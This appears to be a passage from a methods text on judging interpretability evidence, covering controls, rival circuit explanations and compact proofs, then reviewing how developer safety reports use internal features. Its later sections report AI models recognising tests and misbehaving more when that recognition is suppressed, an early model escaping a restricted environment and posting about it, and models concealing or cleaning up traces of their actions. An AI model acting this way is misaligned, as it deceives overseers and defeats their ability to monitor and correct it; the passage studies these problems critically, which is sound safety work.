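A claim has to pass its control before the evidence can support it, but passing doesn't prove the claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested the common practice of naming a feature after a token on which it fires unusually often. The test rejected all 16 fake features. The researchers then removed the features it had accepted most strongly. For 45% of them, removal made the model worse at predicting the named token in particular, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The names therefore carried real information, but more than half of them had no support from the second test.

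A failed control shows only that one method, applied at one place in the network, did not provide the evidence. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3, close to the input words. The network might still use the cue in a later layer, across several positions or in a form that no single direction captures, so the correct verdict is "not established".

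The more often a method detects true claims, the more strongly a failure counts against a claim. Suppose false claims pass a test 5% of the time and true ones 30%. A pass then favours the claim by 6 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.95 to 0.70). If true claims passed 95% of the time instead, a failure would count against the claim by 19 to 1. To find out how often true claims pass, a researcher needs a positive control, a case where the claim is known to be true. Eftekharizadeh's earlier trial, in which 24 parts accounted for most of a known effect, showed that the attribution method could find a large effect on answers, but not that it could find a small effect on explanations.

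### When changing methods becomes a search

Because a failure leaves the question open, a researcher may reasonably try another method. But if ten independent methods each have a 5% chance of passing a false claim, the chance that at least one passes it is about 40%. Reporting only the method that passed the claim would repeat the mistake made with the salmon.

Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for developing methods, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the final test. Methods could change only during development, and the study's report includes the ones that failed at that stage. As with thresholds fixed in advance, choices could not be changed because of a bad final result. The separation mattered for Llama-3.2-1B, where erasing the cue direction had an apparent effect of 0.0018 on the second set of questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final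 set, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Choosing where to intervene requires the same care. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one where the intervention works has run a search, even with a single method. Comparing many possible explanations creates a similar problem. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* scores eight explanations for each model, so it treats a match as consistent with a mechanism but not as proof of it.

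Researchers who need to search can run the same search on the control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a search for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts, which found a difference of 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the group labels 200 times and took the largest difference each time. Those maximums averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so the result is very unlikely to be due to luck from searching many features.

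## Comparing rival explanations of the same network

Random networks and scrambled labels show what score a method gives when a claim has no content. A rival explanation is a harder comparison because it may account for the same results in a different way. A successful prediction favours one explanation over a rival only if the result was less likely under the rival. If an explanation gives a result a probability of 0.9 and its best rival gives it 0.85, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the experiment barely affects the choice between them.

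### Finding an experiment that separates two accounts

The precise statement about head 6 has a rival of this kind. An earlier layer may have already looked up the capital, so that head 6 carries "Rome" and not "Italy". Both accounts predict that swapping between countries will change "Paris" to "Rome", and that swapping between differently worded prompts about the same country will change nothing. If head 6 passed both tests, the results would not favor either account.

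A researcher can look for a better experiment in four steps:

1. *Write the strongest rival.* It should account for every result so far and need no more parts than the original. A sceptical colleague will usually write a better one than the author.
2. *Find an intervention on which the two disagree.* The researcher could copy the head's output from "The capital of Italy is" into "The official language of France is". If the head carries the country, the answer should move to "Italian". If it carries the capital, the answer should stay at "French" or move towards "Rome".
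3. *Check that the intervention can work.* Later layers might ignore head 6 when the question is about languages, and then the answer would stay at "French" whichever account was right. Swapping the head's output between two language prompts would reveal this.
4. *Write down both predictions, then run the experiment.*

Sometimes nobody can find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results. They may then be the same explanation in different words, or the available methods may be too weak to tell them apart. In either case, the author should report both accounts.

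### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

A dispute about small networks shows how hard the second step can be. A permutation is a reordering of a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine this way a group. Each network takes two permutations as input and has to output the combined one. It has a single layer of neurons and only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test it on all of them.

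Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. Such an assignment is called a representation, and a group has a limited number of basic ones. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them in its layer of neurons, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

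> tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because *c*⁻¹ then undoes the combined effect of *a* and *b*. For clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the Fourier method already found in a small transformer.

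Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their explanation. Scores calculated from only two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs, and using only those scores reduced the network's loss by 70%. The tables that convert permutations into activations could have had up to 120 independent dimensions but had 17, the number that the two representations need. The researchers also reported extracting the multiplied matrices from the neurons' activations. Removing the parts they considered essential destroyed the network's performance, while removing the parts they considered noise did no harm.

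In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons check simple facts about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves the object in position 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves that object to some position, and the second moves the object in one particular position to position 5. The combined permutation therefore moves the object from 1 to 5 exactly when these two positions are the same.

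A neuron can check whether two positions match by subtracting the value of one from the value of the other. In one example, the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so the difference is 0 only if the positions match. The neuron also outputs 0 for any negative difference, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. There are 25 combinations of a starting and a final position, and 25 such checks are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. The permutations that move a given object to a given position form a coset, and the networks use other kinds of coset as well.

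Stander and colleagues examined 228 networks, some of them trained on permutations of six objects. Sorting the permutations into cosets explained some of the variation in the input to more than 99% of the neurons, and almost all of it for most of these neurons. They also intervened on 128 of the networks. Swapping the tables for the first and second permutation reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced it to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts for a network that only checks whether a sum is zero. Finally, they changed the neurons to output the size of a negative sum instead of 0. A single neuron could then detect every mismatch, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict.

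They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their own account. If the network counts how many cosets the correct answer shares with each candidate, its outputs will correlate with the matrix scores even if it never multiplies matrices. They looked for the matrices and their products but found them only for the simplest representation, which records whether a permutation is odd or even.

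### Turning an explanation into a proof

Each group of researchers had chosen tests that suited its own account, whereas a compact proof applies the same test to any account. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. This minimum has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower it. An explanation scores well when it yields a high minimum from a short calculation.

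The two extremes are trivial programs that don't use an explanation. One runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. The other guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, which is always true and takes no computation.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and are meant to output the largest, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no layers of neurons. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. According to their explanation, the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

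The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of this explanation. The table gives three of them, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's separate paths separately | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on size | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |

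The second strategy shows that the network is right on a sequence by checking only simpler sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. These checks are enough because of how attention mixes its inputs. The third strategy avoids even these checks by treating many small numbers as one group and assuming the worst case for the whole group.

All the shorter proofs make worst-case assumptions of this kind. Causal scrubbing replaces whatever an explanation leaves out with values from random inputs, while a proof in effect replaces it with the most damaging values possible. Errors that happen to cancel therefore can't raise the guarantee. But a low guarantee may reflect weak mathematics rather than a false explanation. In one strategy, the guarantee fell from 63% to almost zero when the researchers estimated the leftover errors by a cruder method, even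 though their explanation of the network stayed the same.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because this method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. The length of the calculation also gives a concrete measure of complexity, which the score for hard-to-vary explanations lacks. But this length measures the work of checking a guarantee, and an explanation that a computer can check quickly may still be hard for a person to follow.

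### A third account of the permutation networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to examine the dispute about permutations. They also proposed a third account, which depends on the matrices of one representation rearranging five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, just as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron can rearrange its four corners in any order.

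These points connect the two earlier accounts. Each point corresponds to one of the five positions, and the value a neuron gives a position is the location of that position's point along a fixed line. In the example from Stander and colleagues, these values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for every pair of points, and they must all use the same line. When they do, the errors on different inputs are so regular that checking a single input is enough to establish the accuracy of the idealised circuit.

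Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. For each network and each explanation they tested, a program built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculated the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The real network is certain to be right on any input where the margin is larger than this possible difference.

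| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported here |
| Sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee visibly depart from the explanation. Some use different lines for different neurons, and others lack neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues learned from the failures which networks they did not yet understand.

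The coset account's score of 0% is weaker evidence because it depends on how someone translates an informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been harsher than necessary. They did not build a separate proof for the matrix account, which leaves the multiplication step as a black box. The coset account also leaves gaps. Many sets of values would make a neuron's sum zero for a match, but some would make a poor network because mismatches would also give sums close to zero.

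Every network that Wu and colleagues examined has neurons tied to single representations, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and neurons that are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties exactly when it fits their description in terms of points. Both earlier groups described single neurons correctly but wrongly inferred an algorithm for the whole network from those descriptions.

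The third account also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learn one representation much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. The matrix account doesn't explain this difference. In the third account, the common representation needs at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons. Because the frequencies were already known, this is weaker evidence for the account than a successful new prediction would be.

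Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account cannot apply, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, passing them gave it little support. By contrast, a high guarantee from a compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, while a low one is only weak evidence against it.

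### Why proofs are hard to scale

Gross and colleagues identify one main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and each part leaves a small error with no pattern that anyone can describe. In practice these errors partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction. If 100 independent errors are each typically about 1 in size, their sum is typically about 10, while the worst case is 100. Errors can also compound as they pass from one part to the next.

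This happened even in the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several smaller ones, and it is very close to a simple pattern. But when the researchers simplified each smaller matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. A language model has many more layers and too many possible inputs to list. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up some of the certainty of a proof.

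### Counting the explanations that fit

In the permutation dispute, three groups of researchers each came up with one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead searched for all the explanations of a network that meet common standards. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

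A search of one tiny network found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. When each neuron in a circuit was read as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings. Together, these make about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "true" will call it an OR gate, and someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. Swapping activations can test these readings. If the neuron is an OR gate, later neurons should treat activations of 1 and 2 alike, so swapping them should not change the output. If it is an AND gate, swapping 0 and 1 should not change the output. If both swaps change the output, neither reading is complete.

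Causal tests of this kind did not narrow the explanations to one either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had only one explanation in the search that began with circuits, and fewer than 2% had only one in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

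These totals overstate the number of serious rivals. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, so a test for idle parts, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would remove some of them. A completeness test can also reveal when a circuit that works alone plays little part in the full network. But Méloux and colleagues do not expect simplicity to decide between the remaining rivals, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out and to pass several different kinds of test. Their results show that matching outputs and passing interchange tests are not enough to single out one explanation, though stricter standards might be.

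### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the XOR study, each match linked an algorithm's variables to particular neurons. Researchers who study larger networks often allow a more flexible link, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. They translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one coordinate between two inputs, and translate the result back. The translation, called an alignment map, is usually a linear one that rotates or reflects the axes. A computer searches for the map that gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy.

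Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, with perfect accuracy. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
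- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because no layer loses information, a layer's activations identify the input that produced them. The map can therefore encode the activations so that each coordinate identifies the input on its own. The input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so each variable can be read from its coordinate, even if the network never calculates it.

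The map must also handle swaps, which combine coordinates from different inputs in ways that never occur in normal operation. The builder of the map can translate each such combination back into any activations the map has not already used. By the third assumption, infinitely many activations make the later layers give the output that the algorithm requires, so the builder can choose from these. The swap then has exactly the predicted effect, because the builder used the algorithm to choose the activations.

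Real maps have to be learned from examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a flexible map, a neural network of up to eight layers, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover such models, so the problem in practice is broader than the theorem shows. With a linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own performance.

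Accuracy with the flexible maps was low when the test prompts used names absent from the training prompts. In a smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, apparently because even the flexible map was too small. Testing on new names and on random networks can therefore expose many empty matches, although neither test is a guarantee.

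An unrestricted map between network and algorithm is the extreme case of a loose template, because the researcher fills in the map after choosing the algorithm. Every algorithm for the task would pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports none of them.

Philosophers had met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, can be said to run any simple program. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If a program has the steps A, B, A, B, someone can define A as "the rock's first or third state" and B as "its second or fourth", and the rock has then run it. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movement would have the right structure.

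A common reply, developed by David Chalmers among others, is that a real computer would also have gone through the right steps if its input or state had been different, while Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. Interchange interventions apply this reply by testing what the network does when a variable changes. The theorem shows that the reply is insufficient if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, because it can also contain the right answer for every change.

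Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some studies have found information stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and offer no general solution. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some compromise between a map's complexity and its accuracy. An author can at least fix the permitted maps before the search, and report the accuracy of simple and complex maps on trained and random networks. A match found with a simple map only in the trained network is much better evidence than one found with a complex map in both.

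### Checking every step of an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, take a different approach. They set out conditions, which they call axioms, for a valid explanation of a network. The explanation has to be a program with as many steps as the network has stages. It also needs two translations at each stage, one from activations to the program's symbols and one back. The four main axioms require the following to hold on all but a small share ε of inputs:

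1. After any number of stages, the translated activations match the program's own state at that point.
2. Each single step of the program, given the translated activations from the stage before, gives the right next state.
3. Replacing all the network's stages up to some point with the program's steps leaves the network's output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single stage with the program's step leaves the output unchanged.

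A tester can estimate ε for each axiom, with an error range, by counting the failures in a sample of inputs.

The first and third axioms are needed because small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs and the errors are independent, all ten are right on only about 82% of inputs. An explanation could then pass every single-step test and still describe the whole computation poorly. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the best-known study of the modular addition network tested its steps separately but not in combination.

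Palumbo and colleagues mainly criticize causal scrubbing and interchange interventions for comparing only outputs, whereas their first two axioms compare the intermediate states directly. They applied the axioms to the modular addition network and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They report that the second network first reads the formula's clauses and then evaluates it under different assignments of true and false to its variables.

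The axioms don't rule out an empty match, because the four conditions don't limit how complicated the translations can be. A translation that identified the input and ran the program on it would satisfy the first axiom for any program. The axioms also test whether an explanation is good enough, so two rivals may both pass. Checking them takes less work than a compact proof because a sample of inputs is enough, but the result is a statistical estimate rather than the guarantee a proof gives.

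### When several accounts can all be true

Someone defending an explanation against a rival may reply that both are true. An engineer, for example, can describe a calculator in terms of arithmetic or transistors without contradiction. Méloux and colleagues accept that both can be true, and count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way, and still disagree about the algorithm or where in the network it runs.

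The reply that two accounts describe a network at different levels is legitimate only when someone can show how the accounts fit together. Wu and colleagues did this for the two properties of neurons in the permutation networks by proving that both follow from the third account. Supporters of the two accounts should be able to say which parts of one make up each part of the other, and the accounts should predict the same result for every intervention that both describe.

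The reply fails by this standard in the original dispute, because the two accounts covered the same neurons on the same inputs and disagreed about what those neurons calculate. In one account the layer of neurons multiplied matrices, and in the other it compared positions. The accounts of head 6 as carrying "Italy" or "Rome" also conflict, because they predict different answers to the question about France's official language.

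Two rival accounts can also each be true of a different network. The third account of the permutation networks fits only about half of them, although all 100 had the same design and task. An explanation of one network therefore does not rule out a rival account of another, and it may not hold for a newly trained copy.

A more practical reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter so long as an explanation helps people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable position if whoever offers the explanation states its purpose. If two accounts correctly predict which intervention will change an answer, someone who only wants to change the answer can use either. But the accounts have been shown to be useful only for the inputs and interventions that researchers have tried. On new ones their predictions may differ, and the user will then need to know which account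 describes what the network does.

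## Checking the internal evidence in published safety reports

Few readers of a developer's safety report can repeat its experiments, because they don't have the model's weights. They have to judge each finding about the model's internals from its wording and from what the developer discloses about the method. Five questions help:

1. What exactly does the finding claim? It may be that the model contains some information, that the information affects what the model does, or that the model is safe in some respect.
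2. Who or what named the feature, and from which texts?
3. What control did the developer run?
4. What result would have counted against the claim?
5. Which safety conclusion would have to change if the finding were wrong?

Developers publish such findings mainly in system cards, which describe the tests on a new model. A reader often needs a separate risk report to answer the fifth question. In that report, the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are.

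### What Anthropic's 2024 sketch asked for

In 2024, Roger Grosse published three sketches of possible safety cases on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They cover future models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. In the sketch that relies on mechanistic interpretability, researchers would use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and then watch for them while the model was in use. Under the rule quoted in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one if these features activated "more than a handful of times in deployment".

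The rule specifies a result that would count against the model and what the developer must do about it. But it protects people only if researchers have found the right features. Goldowsky-Dill points out that finding them is hard because a feature of high concern almost never activates on harmless text, and a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training texts. Researchers could look for the features in transcripts of harmful behaviour, or in the model before its safety training, but they would need evidence that the same features work in the deployed model.

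Features of "medium concern" are easier to find than those of high concern, because they are harmless in some contexts. For example, a "deception" feature found when a model lies while playing a shady car salesman might also activate when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor. In reply, a defender of the sketch accepted that finding features of high concern was an open problem, and suggested that the rule might need a combination of features, for instance that harmful intent is active while features for fictional characters are not.

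Under the sketch, researchers would also change features to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, and build deliberately misaligned models to see whether their tools could expose the misalignment. Grosse did not present this evidence as sufficient. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the sketches, quotes the admission that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

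Anthropic released its first complete argument of this kind in October 2025, as a pilot exercise covering Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work that involved hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine routes to catastrophe. The earlier plan was to argue separately that a model lacks dangerous abilities, that it is aligned and that people can control it, but Bowman's team found that this did not suit current models.

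### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an experiment close to one that the sketch had proposed. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's researchers therefore suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, and compared the effect with that of random directions. They did this in honeypot scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave, and in longer conversations with an auditor.

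Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* names two such features, "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Both were active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model say much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

Three claims are at stake here, and each could have failed:

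- *The features affect whether the model mentions a test.* The claim would have failed if the remarks had continued, or if random directions had reduced them just as much.
- *Some of the model's good behaviour depends on the features.* The claim would have failed if suppression had left the behaviour unchanged.
- *The model behaves equally well when it does not recognise a test.* This is the claim a developer would most like to make. An increase in misbehaviour counts against it, and Anthropic reported such an increase.

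Anthropic deserves credit for running an experiment that could produce unwelcome results and for publishing them. The evidence for its feature names is weaker. A feature called "rationalism and AI safety" may respond to that whole subject. Suppressing it might make the model misbehave because safety considerations have less influence on its behaviour, even if it recognises the test as well as before. Suppressing random directions can't rule this out, since they have no particular connection with tests or safety. A better control would suppress features that relate to rules and ethics but not to tests. If misbehaviour rose by the same amount, test recognition would not be the explanation. Researchers could also strengthen the original features during an ordinary task, which should make the model start remarking that the task looks like a test.

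Incomplete suppression would cause the opposite error. A model might stop mentioning the test while still recognising it, so a low rate of misbehaviour after suppression is only weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

Anthropic also found that the two representations grew stronger during training. Transformer takes this to mean that the model was learning to notice when researchers were setting it up. The measurement alone doesn't establish this, because the representations may have grown stronger on all kinds of text. Researchers would need to show that they grew more on test scenarios than on realistic tasks of the same kind, and to know how much features usually change during training.

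### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers also use features to search for bad behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, says that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features have names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to find the features that influence the output. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly, and ablating the feature can contradict that estimate.

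Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes acted deceptively or without permission. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

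This finding could mean only that the model's activations during these episodes resembled its activations on text about concealment. Testing that claim requires a comparison with innocent cases, such as a model that deletes temporary files because the user asked it to. A stronger reading is that the model knew it was hiding something, and that this knowledge helped cause the act. Testing this reading requires an intervention. If the "avoiding suspicion" feature drives concealment, suppressing it should make the model stop concealing its actions but carry on with the rest of the task.

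It is harder to say what would have counted against either claim. Suppose a model had wiped its logs while the "avoiding suspicion" feature was inactive. Researchers might have concluded that the model meant no harm, that the feature had the wrong name, or that the relevant feature was in another layer. Unless they choose between these interpretations beforehand, they can treat an active feature as confirmation without counting an inactive one against the explanation.

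The same system card contains a behavioural finding that is much easier to check because it specifies a comparison and a size. As *Section 4b* summarises it, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, which shows that a model can do worse on this test. A claim about concealment could be equally specific by predicting how much more active the feature will be when a model hides an action than when it takes the same action openly.

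The standard is lower when features only help people decide which transcripts to read. Anthropic's search found two clear cases in which Mythos Preview had cleaned up traces of its actions, and a person can confirm such cases from the transcript without trusting the feature's name. For Claude Opus 4.7, the company similarly selected transcripts in which a feature's activation passed the 99th percentile. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, about 1% will pass however well the model behaves, so the number that pass doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is.

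Nor does a successful search reveal how much it missed. Imagine 100,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a cover-up, and a search that selects 1,000 and finds two of the 20. A random selection would find two or more only about 1.7% of the time, so the feature is probably helping. But the search has still missed 18 cases, and nobody knows it, because in practice the total is unknown. Reading another 1,000 transcripts at random would probably find none of them. (Planting known cases gives a better estimate.)

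Readers should also check which model a finding comes from. The incidents above involved early versions of Mythos Preview, and a feature may behave differently after further training. Even the developer can mix models up. A day after publishing the system card, Anthropic removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had mistakenly attributed to Mythos Preview.

### "Largely able" and "only modest"

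Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". It adds that evaluation awareness "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects", and calls the trend worth watching closely. Mentions of being in a test are also much more common in Sonnet 5's output than in earlier models' output.

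The statement about distinguishing evaluations from real use is a claim about decodability, so it could fail if a probe could not separate the two kinds of text. But a probe might succeed even if the model never represented the idea of a test, because evaluations differ from real use in length, format and subject. One control is to train a simple classifier on the words alone. Another is to test the probe on a type of evaluation that was absent from its training data.

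Because this statement is bad news for the developer, a loose version of it does limited harm. If it is wrong, Anthropic will have been more cautious than necessary. The statement about modest effects is the reassuring one, so it needs a tighter wording. "Modest" sets no limit, and "so far" allows for any later result. Here is an invented version that could fail:

> In 2,000 runs of a fixed set of honeypot scenarios, suppressing the directions that best separate evaluations from real use raises the rate of harmful actions by less than 2 percentage points, compared with suppressing random directions of the same size. After suppression, a newly trained probe distinguishes evaluations from real use with at most 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. If the probe does better, the experiment supports no conclusion about behaviour.

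The condition on the probe helps rule out incomplete suppression, although another kind of probe might still recover the signal. The number of runs matters because harmful actions are rare. If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, the 95% margin of error on the increase is roughly 3.4 percentage points with 100 runs in each condition and about 0.75 points with 2,000, so 100 runs would be too few to distinguish a harmless result from a failure.

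### How a finding reaches the risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where internal evidence could affect a conclusion about safety. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk and treats misalignment the most formally, as a set of numbered claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it. The term means dangerous aims that a model has across most situations and that nobody has noticed.

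| Ground | How unlikely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this ground |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Anthropic's system cards include the study of model internals in the alignment assessment, so internal findings affect the argument mainly through the last row. They could matter a good deal there, because Anthropic says only that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Claim 6). The remaining safeguards therefore provide limited assurance if Claim 3 is false.

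Four moderate grounds can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could undermine both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models. Suppose each of these would miss a misaligned model one time in five. Both would miss it 4% of the time if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if they always failed together. Anthropic lists as a limitation in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Experiments that suppress test recognition matter more to the case than features for guilt or manipulation, because they address a weakness that several grounds share.

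However, behavioural evidence did change the overall rating. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The wording of such reports can change after publication, so it helps to read the list of corrections. Anthropic made several edits to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview three days after releasing it. One clarified that some passages about risk covered only failures similar to those already found in the model. Another clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Both edits made a claim narrower and easier to judge. A third replaced a reference to one specific evaluation with "our evaluations", which may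 be more accurate but gives readers less to check.

### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

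They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so a low rating from those methods is weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Internal evidence can't have influenced this judgement much, because METR relied mainly on what the models were unable to do, and features that suggest good intentions would instead support the alignment part of the argument. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

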